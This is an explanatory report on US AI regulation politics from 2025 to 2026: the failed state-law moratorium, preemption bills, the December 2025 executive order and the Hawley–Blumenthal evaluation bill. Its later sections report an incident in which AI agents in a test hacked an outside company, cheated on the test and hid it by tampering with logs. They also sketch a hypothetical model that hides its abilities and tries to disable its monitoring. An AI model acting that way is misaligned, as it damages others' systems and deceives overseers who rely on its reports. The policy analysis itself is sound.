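Cruz insisted afterwards that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He was defending his own work, but the claim isn't absurd. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also thought until hours before the vote that it might survive. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, the Democrats would have needed Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins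 all to vote with them.

Neil Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, said that the lopsided vote was a way to save face. By his account, once Republican leaders knew they would lose, they preferred to show unity rather than put each Republican's position on record. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Chilson on many issues, saw no reason to doubt this explanation and changed the end of his post to include it.

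Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) partly supports Chilson's account. It reports that Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz evidently wanted to avoid a roll call, and if there had to be one, voting almost unanimously was the next best way for him and his colleagues to hide the split. This doesn't prove coordination, because senators could have decided separately to vote that way. Few politicians want to go on record for a provision that is about to lose and that their own governor has condemned.

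Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban, but he may not have supported it. Mowshowitz says Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. Brown and O'Brien mention only that he opposed Trump's wider bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation recalled that Tillis had just decided not to seek reelection, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", but he made that remark about his retirement, two days before the vote. None of the three accounts quotes him on the moratorium, so his reason remains uncertain.

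The vote is even weaker evidence of whether senators wanted to regulate AI. The amendment created no rule and endorsed no state law. A senator could dislike both the moratorium and regulation, and Cornyn came close to that position. He worried about the ban's effect on Texas but doubted that Congress could write a federal rule that would keep up with the technology. The roll call does show that by four in the morning no Republican, except possibly Tillis, was willing to defend the ban in public. That was a real defeat for a measure that had started with the support of the White House and the leaders of both chambers.

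### The opponents' reasons

The reasons opponents gave in letters, posts, interviews and speeches fall into seven groups. The last column of the table shows whether Cruz could have answered each objection by exempting some state laws from the ban, which was how he tried to split the opposition.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they pointed to | Could an exemption have answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
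| **Children** | Blackburn, Paxton, the governors, parents' and anti-exploitation groups | Sexual deepfakes, abuse images, chatbots that encourage suicide | Yes, and the Blackburn–Cruz deal tried to |
| **Artists** | Blackburn, the governors | Copied voices and likenesses, copyright | Yes, and the deal tried to |
| **States' rights** | The governors, Greene, Paxton | Washington taking away powers without debate | No, though a federal law might have satisfied some |
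| **Distrust of large companies** | Bannon, Davis, Blackburn | An "amnesty" for monopolists | No |
| **Bias against conservatives** | Blackburn, the Media Research Center | Companies' past treatment of conservative speech | Yes, by sparing state laws against censorship |
| **Jobs** | State legislators, some Republicans in Congress | Workers losing their jobs to AI | Partly |
| **Catastrophic risk** | Bannon and the Alliance for Secure AI; Greene only vaguely | AI that improves itself or "goes rogue" | Yes, by sparing frontier-model laws, but the deal did not |

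Harm to children was the reason opponents gave most often, and it had the most vivid cases. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote one of the appeals to lawmakers. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *A Trojan Horse in Congress* cited schoolgirls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them, and 7,000 reports of AI-generated child exploitation in two years. IAPP's *A view from DC* called the people who held out on this issue "kids-first purists" and attributed the moratorium's final defeat to their dispute with Cruz.

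The moratorium's opponents meant different things by states' rights. Greene treated the ban as a violation in itself. Sanders called its removal "a monumental win for Republican Governors", and the governors wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy". A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, defended the states' right to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She wanted federal law to override state law eventually, but only if she approved of the federal law. Paxton also favored a limited federal law, with guardrails on national security and interstate commerce, that would leave states free to deal with harm to their own residents. Even Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and one of the ban's most active opponents, accepted that Congress might override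 a targeted set of state AI laws if it put a federal framework in their place. Many of these people would therefore have been open to a different kind of preemption, so the vote was not necessarily a permanent commitment to state regulation.

Distrust of large companies united the conservative opponents more than any single policy did. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that "animus" toward Big Tech among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". It was also the objection Cruz was least able to meet. He could exempt a voice-cloning law from the moratorium, but no exemption would have persuaded Bannon that technology companies deserved ten years without state rules.

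The distrust had a lot to do with speech. Thierer, in remarks that appear in the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, traced part of it to anger that technology companies had removed Trump from their platforms. Others remembered how social media companies had handled posts about COVID-19 and elections, and concluded that they should not be left unchecked on AI. The backlash against censorship had led Republicans in Washington to attack "AI safety" as a cover for speech control, but here it led conservatives to defend state AI laws. Whether it helps or hurts regulation seems to depend on whether conservatives see the likely censor as a federal agency, whose power they want to reduce, or a company like Google or Meta, which they want someone to be able to restrain.

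Cruz appealed to the other version of the grievance when he conceded on the Senate floor, listing those who "hated the moratorium". According to Brown and O'Brien, he named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the leader of a teachers' union, and transgender and left-wing groups, which he accused of wanting to use Democratic states' rules to "mandate woke AI". Cruz was right that groups on the left, including the Center for American Progress, had fought the ban. Some opponents did want rules against algorithmic discrimination, and many conservatives regard such rules as a way of writing progressive views into AI. But he left out the Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who also opposed the ban. The state legislators had even cited algorithmic discrimination among AI's harms, in a letter that 130 Republicans signed.

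Cruz's speech does not show that the "woke AI" argument fails with Republicans, because he had already lost when he gave it and no votes depended on it. The argument could well be more effective against a bill that creates new rules than it was in defense of a ban on state rules.

Jobs came up less often. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists the threat to jobs among the dissenting Republicans' arguments, along with deepfakes and states' rights. The governors wrote that AI would "significantly alter our industries, jobs, and ways of life", but the laws they defended did not deal with employment.

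### The place of catastrophic risk

Mowshowitz was pleased that the moratorium failed but unhappy with the debate. He thought the opposition that defeated it had essentially nothing to do with the dangers he worries about most, and that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan had mentioned them aloud. He presumed, however, that fear of those dangers had a large influence in the background.

The official record supports him. The governors did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the closest they came was a promise to curb "AI's worst excesses". Blackburn's article after the vote covers copyright, voices, likenesses and sexual abuse material. Its most futuristic example is a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. Cantwell, a Democrat, did not raise those dangers either in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium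 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, where she spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

Rogan was not the only exception outside the official letters, and Bannon was the most important. Two weeks before the vote, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) described how he and others on the right feared the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and its progress runs out of control. On his podcast, Bannon counted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and pointed out that they themselves were talking about a "Big Bang" in AI. His listeners therefore heard about runaway AI and the moratorium in the same weeks, but when Davis asked them to call the Senate, his slogan was about amnesty and monopolies.

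Greene made a broader argument, writing that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so restricting the states for that long was "potentially dangerous". Paxton called AI "powerful and potentially dangerous". Neither named a catastrophe, but their reasoning would apply to one. People worried about catastrophic risk often make the same argument, which doesn't require belief in a particular disaster.

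The clearest exception was an advertising campaign intended to turn the right against the moratorium by appealing to catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser's group, planned to show conservatives past warnings about superhuman AI "going rogue" from politicians on their own side, including Cruz. The ads were to run on Fox News's streaming service, on Newsmax and online, with a focus on viewers in Washington. Whether the campaign changed any senator's mind is unknown, and Steinhauser himself made a states' rights argument when The Texas Tribune asked him about the ban.

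Some ordinary callers also raised the subject. At least one script for calls to senators warned that AI could cause mass harm within a few years. Others tailored their message to the listener. On a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risk, a contributor to the thread *[urgent] Americans* advised callers to discuss the ban's effects instead of Senate procedure, since the effects might persuade even conservatives who cared about states' rights.

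AI safety groups did much of the organizing. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI in particular, and doubts that Blackburn would have changed her mind without them. But in public, these groups mostly made other people's arguments. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for instance, told The Texas Tribune that states should be free to respond to new concerns about the workforce or online safety.

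This was honest, and Mowshowitz defends it. Opponents of a bad bill can fairly point out all its flaws, including those that are not their main concern. He thinks passing a good bill is different, because supporters have to explain what it is for. The people who defeated the moratorium only had to agree to oppose it. To write a law together, Bannon, the governors and the AI safety groups would have had to decide what it should require, and their letters and speeches give little sign that they would have agreed.

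Transformer goes further and argues that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would probably have passed. Blackburn's brief support for the compromise and the governors' letter are both good evidence for this. None of the laws the governors described in the letter dealt with frontier models, so a narrower ban would have left all of them in force and given the governors much less reason to write.

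The bet is a closer call than it sounds, however, because the Democrats could still have won without Blackburn if Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins had joined them. Hawley distrusts the companies so much that he would probably have voted no regardless. It is harder to guess what the other three would have done about a ban that left their own states' laws alone. Davis could also have kept his amnesty slogan almost unchanged, since a ban on frontier-model laws would have protected only the very largest companies.

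## Later attempts to override state AI laws

In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate vote, Republican leaders tried again. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said they wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

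The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the sponsors no longer had to tie the ban to a payment. But the bill effectively needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven senators from outside the Republican Party would have had to accept the ban to pass a defense bill they wanted. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the ban a "poison pill".

Trump, who had mostly kept out of the public argument in June, wrote on his social network on 18 November that the country must have one federal standard. He told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. He also took up the complaint about censorship, saying that some states were producing "Woke AI" and bringing up the black George Washington that Vance had mentioned in Paris.

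Congress still did not enact the ban. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, who opposed it, told Quinlan that prominent Republicans such as Thune and Mike Johnson had not done much to promote it. He said the opponents included children's safety groups, states' rights organizations, and civil rights groups like his own. The governors' complaint in June about burying the ban in a huge bill applied at least as well to a military bill. A public demand from Trump might still have saved the moratorium in July, when he needed only Republican votes.

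### The December 2025 executive order

Trump's advisers were already drafting an executive order in November, and he signed it on 11 December. In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeated the complaints that 50 sets of rules burden companies and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He added that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models".

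He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any the task force should look at.

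States with laws on the list would also lose money from BEAD, the broadband fund that Cruz had tried to use. The order covers only "non-deployment" funds, roughly what a state has left after paying to build its networks, so states could lose less than under Cruz's first version. Trump also asked agencies to consider limiting their other discretionary grants to states that either do not pass a conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the money.

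Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Trump gave Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a consulting role in nearly every step.

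Trump's example of a law that distorts the truth was Colorado's 2024 ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers unequal effects on protected groups as well as unequal treatment. Suppose a bank's model predicts that applicants from one group will default more often, and the bank complies with the law by adjusting the scores so that the groups fare equally well. In Trump's view, the state has forced the model to produce a false result. The legal argument is that a company that presents an adjusted score as accurate is deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids, and that federal law overrides the state law because a state can't require what federal law forbids.

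The argument has gaps. A risk score is a prediction, and adjusting it does not make it false in the way a wrong date is. Also, if the bank disclosed the adjustment, it would deceive nobody and could obey both laws.

SB 53 does not require any model to change an answer, so the complaint about truthful outputs hardly applies to it. Another clause in the order might apply, because it required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 works largely through disclosure, and a company could argue that California is forcing it to speak. That argument may well fail, since courts have often let states require businesses to disclose plain facts. Still, opponents can attack a law on free-speech grounds even if it contains no speech policy.

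Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill that his advisers were to draft for Congress, and they don't bind the task force or the Commerce Department. Like the exemptions Blackburn negotiated in June, they don't cover laws on catastrophic risk. Trump also wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. These goals are close to Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives", and he was probably trying to answer the people who had defeated the moratorium.

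### What the order has changed

An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch and can't repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law only when it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorized. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point four days after the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can still make a state law expensive to keep. The Justice Department can challenge the law in court, though a judge has to agree, and agencies can attach conditions to grants where Congress has given them the discretion.

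Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had decided either case, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, because the legislature had already amended the act and Polis had supported a federal pause on state AI laws in 2025.

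The FTC's policy statement was due in March 2026, but the commissioners didn't vote until 1 July, when they agreed 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed version. Under the proposal, federal law "impliedly" overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to override state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law, and courts don't have to accept it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

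Democratic states mostly continued to regulate AI. California had the most to lose, because it has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The White House had more success with Republicans in Utah, where a frontier-model bill failed after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

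On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By then Blackburn, who had done much to defeat the moratorium, was asking for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This was largely consistent with her earlier position, since she had always wanted the right kind of federal law to override state law. Her draft would give AI developers a legal duty of care toward users.

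### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

In early 2025, Obernolte said that Congress could not preempt state AI laws without offering a federal rule in their place. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that offered one, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte had tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on, according to LawAI, the institute whose analysis had helped defeat the Blackburn–Cruz deal. Days before the release, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which IAPP interpreted as a turn toward oversight, at least on national security.

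The draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not on state laws about how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document in which Trahan's office listed laws that would be blocked, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office also wrote that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those frontier safety laws, but Trahan's document suggests that it would, and DLA Piper also thought it could in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

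In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year. IAPP noted that these duties closely resembled those in the state laws they would replace, except that the audit requirements went much further than the ones Illinois had just approved. Preemption would therefore have made the rules on audits stricter, which the moratorium would not have done.

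Critics on the left opposed the draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of their colleagues had helped to release it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor of state rules into a federal ceiling. He had been open to such a trade in 2025, so he evidently thought this one offered too little. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her criticism overlooked the audits the draft offered, and many of the laws she had in mind govern the use of AI, which the draft left to the states.

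On the right, the objection from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI matters more for an alliance over catastrophic risk. His group was founded to address that danger, and he praised the draft for taking up catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it because he thought the states were giving up too much. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, adding that state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more for Americans.

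The draft also met opposition from industry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors free markets, did not expect it to pass easily either. He argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) that overriding state AI laws requires a deal between the parties, and that even a deal may not be enough.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which deals only with frontier models. It turns one part of the June draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

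The bill requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.

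The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must retain a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This review goes well beyond an ordinary compliance audit, which a company could pass by following an inadequate plan.

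If the verifiers conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. A developer that disobeys an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop a model.

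The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists no duty concerning bias, misinformation or offensive content. The federal bill thus separates catastrophic risk from those issues, and its lead sponsor, Obernolte, is a Republican. He said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that it covers a handful of companies and spares startups.

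The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and rules for state purchases. The word "new" could be read to spare existing laws, but the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

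| | Moratorium, 2025 | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws blocked** | Most laws regulating AI | Laws on developing AI models | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| **Duration** | Ten years, later five | Three years | No end date in the summary |
| **Federal rule in exchange** | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits, verification of the largest developers, emergency orders |
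| **State child-safety laws** | Blocked, then exempt subject to the burden test | Survive if they govern use or deployment | Survive |
| **SB 53** | Blocked | Replaced | Replaced |

The FRONTIER Act is close to the narrower moratorium that, in Transformer's view, could have passed in 2025, but it adds a federal rule. It would probably leave in place every law that the 17 Republican governors defended in their letter. People who opposed the moratorium to protect children or musicians therefore have little reason to oppose this bill, though those who object to Washington taking powers from the states still have reason to.

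Congress has not voted on the idea. House leaders referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

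### Preemption in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). In response, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

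A federal floor addresses Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling and should address much of Steinhauser's. It should also suit defenders of states' rights better than any earlier version. It does not help conservatives like Senator Daines, who feared that California would end up writing the rules for Montana, and it removes much of the uniformity that Obernolte wanted the bill to bring to a patchwork of state laws. A floor is also hard to apply when one law requires more frequent audits and another requires faster incident reports, because someone has to decide which is more protective.

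The industry would also get less than it asked for. CCIA has claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Even on the group's own assumptions, the savings would presumably shrink if stricter state laws survive, because companies would still have to comply with them.

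The outgoing Republican majorities can pass laws until January, and the annual defense bill is again before Congress. But Broadband Breakfast's review of 29 November treats preemption as a matter for the new House. A ban on state AI laws that sets no federal rule in their place has little chance in that House, since Democrats uniformly opposed the moratorium in 2025.

A federal law that imposes real duties faces a different obstacle. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, points out that members of the new Congress want stronger AI rules than Trump does and that he can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many more Republicans to defy the president than the four or five senators who openly fought the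 moratorium.

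## Two Senate approaches: Hawley's and Blackburn's bills

Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn both helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025, and both have since proposed federal rules for frontier models. Hawley's rules are in a short bill that deals with little else. Blackburn copied that bill, almost unchanged, into a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covers child safety, copyright, voice cloning and audits for political bias.

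### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley introduced his bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. This requirement stops a regulator from gradually extending the rules to smaller companies, but it would also make the rules slow to adapt if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

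The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The choice of department is less odd than it looks, since Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and has long experience with secret and dangerous technology. Its testers would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which means an incident that involves at least one of these:

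- loss of control, for example a model that pursues goals its designers did not intend or resists being shut down;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use the model as a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", in which a model deceives the people who build or run it, perhaps by hiding what it can do;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

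An attempt at any of these also counts. The definitions are much looser than California's, which set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. In Hawley's bill, a model loses control if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would include a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in one paragraph. Such loose definitions do little harm while the government is only collecting data, but they would matter a great deal if Congress later used them to decide who gets a license.

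The last item on the list is the most populist. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, the senators presented the program as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and workers. Mass unemployment falls outside both California's definition of catastrophic risk and speech policy.

The bill has no rule on misinformation, offensive content or political bias. Its only possible basis for speech policy is the phrase "civil liberties", which it doesn't define. One Secretary of Energy might therefore test whether models suppress conservative opinions, and another whether they help the police discriminate. But the bill joins civil liberties, competition and labor markets with "and", so on a literal reading an incident would have to erode all three to count.

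### One model's path through the program

Suppose the bill is law, the program is running, and an imaginary company called Northfield wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Northfield becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start the training run. It must then participate in the program and give the department any material needed for testing, which may include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers the model learns in training that make it work).

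The department's testers would try to get around the model's safeguards at least as skillfully as a sophisticated attacker could, and would arrange independent outside assessments where feasible. If they found that the model sometimes plays down its abilities and that it twice tried to switch off its monitoring software, they would give Northfield a formal report on the risks they found, and the program would recommend ways to contain them.

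Northfield could still release the model. The bill prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part in the program and handing over the requested information, but a company that does both complies even if its report is terrible. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

If Northfield refused to hand over the weights and released the model, it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million a year, which would ruin most startups, though the largest developers could afford it. But the bill sets no maximum, so a court could presumably fine a rich company much more.

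The bill also does not say how long testing may take or whether a developer has to wait for the results. If taking part only means cooperating with requests, Northfield could release its model during testing. If it means finishing the tests, a slow or hostile department could delay a release for months without having to find the model dangerous. AI companies would have good reason to ask Congress to settle this before it voted.

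The public might learn little about Northfield's results, because the testing is classified and the bill sends the detailed report to the developer. SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments. Secrecy makes sense for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but less so for the other tests, such as those on labor markets.

The bill would leave decisions about permanent oversight to Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would send Congress a plan based on what it had learned from testing models like Northfield's. If the program took its full 90 days to open, its staff would have about nine months for testing before the plan was due. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing, propose ways to monitor AI hardware, and consider whether the government needs a new agency. The department would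 update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by its potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Those options may include "potential nationalization". Republican senators rarely ask a federal department to consider taking over the country's most valuable technology companies, even as a last resort.

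Hawley called his bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about industrial security rules, had called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because companies would have to provide information or pay a penalty. The post predicted that real regulation would follow and noted that the bill provides no new money.

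Hawley is right about the immediate effect on a company that cooperates. The blog is probably right about what the bill would lead to, because the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the evidence it needs for federal oversight, and the licensing plan is due in less than a year. The lack of money is a more practical problem. If the department could not afford enough expert testers, it would either test badly or make developers wait.

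### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

Events in 2026 made Hawley's definitions look less far-fetched. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

Hawley responded in September with an investigation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions and wrote that Americans deserved to know about "AI models going rogue" (IAPP, 2026). The governors and most of the senators had avoided such language during the moratorium fight.

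Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S.2938. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, connects the letter to a wider burst of activity that began when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their companies' products. Republican leaders did not schedule a vote before the election recess. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, noted that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, so S.2938 also had plenty of competition.

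On 30 September, Hawley held a hearing of the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He had invited Altman, who declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) summarizes testimony on the July attack by Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

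The attack fits several categories that Hawley and Blumenthal had listed ten months earlier. The agents went beyond their assigned task, deceived the people running them and tried to undermine oversight.

The attack also exposed a gap in the bill. S.2938 prohibits companies from deploying a model without taking part in the program, but "deploy" covers only giving people outside the company access to it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during one of the company's own tests. The bill would already have required a developer in OpenAI's position to cooperate with the Department of Energy, but it would not have stopped the developer from running the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, came closer to what the case required when he told the senators that evaluations should be mandatory during development and internal use.

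### Who pays for the damage

The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced a second proposal, to hold companies liable for what their agents do. By 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democratic senator, had introduced it as a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under the plan Hawley described, developers would be liable if they designed an agent recklessly, and users if they deployed one recklessly. He also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who send an agent to commit a crime.

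"If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley told the subcommittee. He gave the examples of agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank so that customers can't get their money (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He argued that AI is a product and that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the harm. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026) also reports that Hawley wants AI developers held to product-liability standards.

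Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supported the idea but said criminal charges could be hard to bring. Hacking laws usually require proof that a person intended the crime, so a prosecutor may have no case if nobody at a company wanted its agents to attack anyone. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for physical injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, which would make companies pay for these harms however careful they had been.

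Hawley's standard falls in between. Someone suing over an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have to prove intent, but would probably have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The case would then depend on the company's internal records, which are the hardest evidence for an outsider to get. S.2938 could help, because a classified federal report warning a developer about a particular danger would be strong evidence that the developer knew, if the court could see it.

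Existing law may already cover some of these attacks. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Ohm told Liu that existing laws may apply but that courts would take a long time to sort them out, and he preferred a clear statute.

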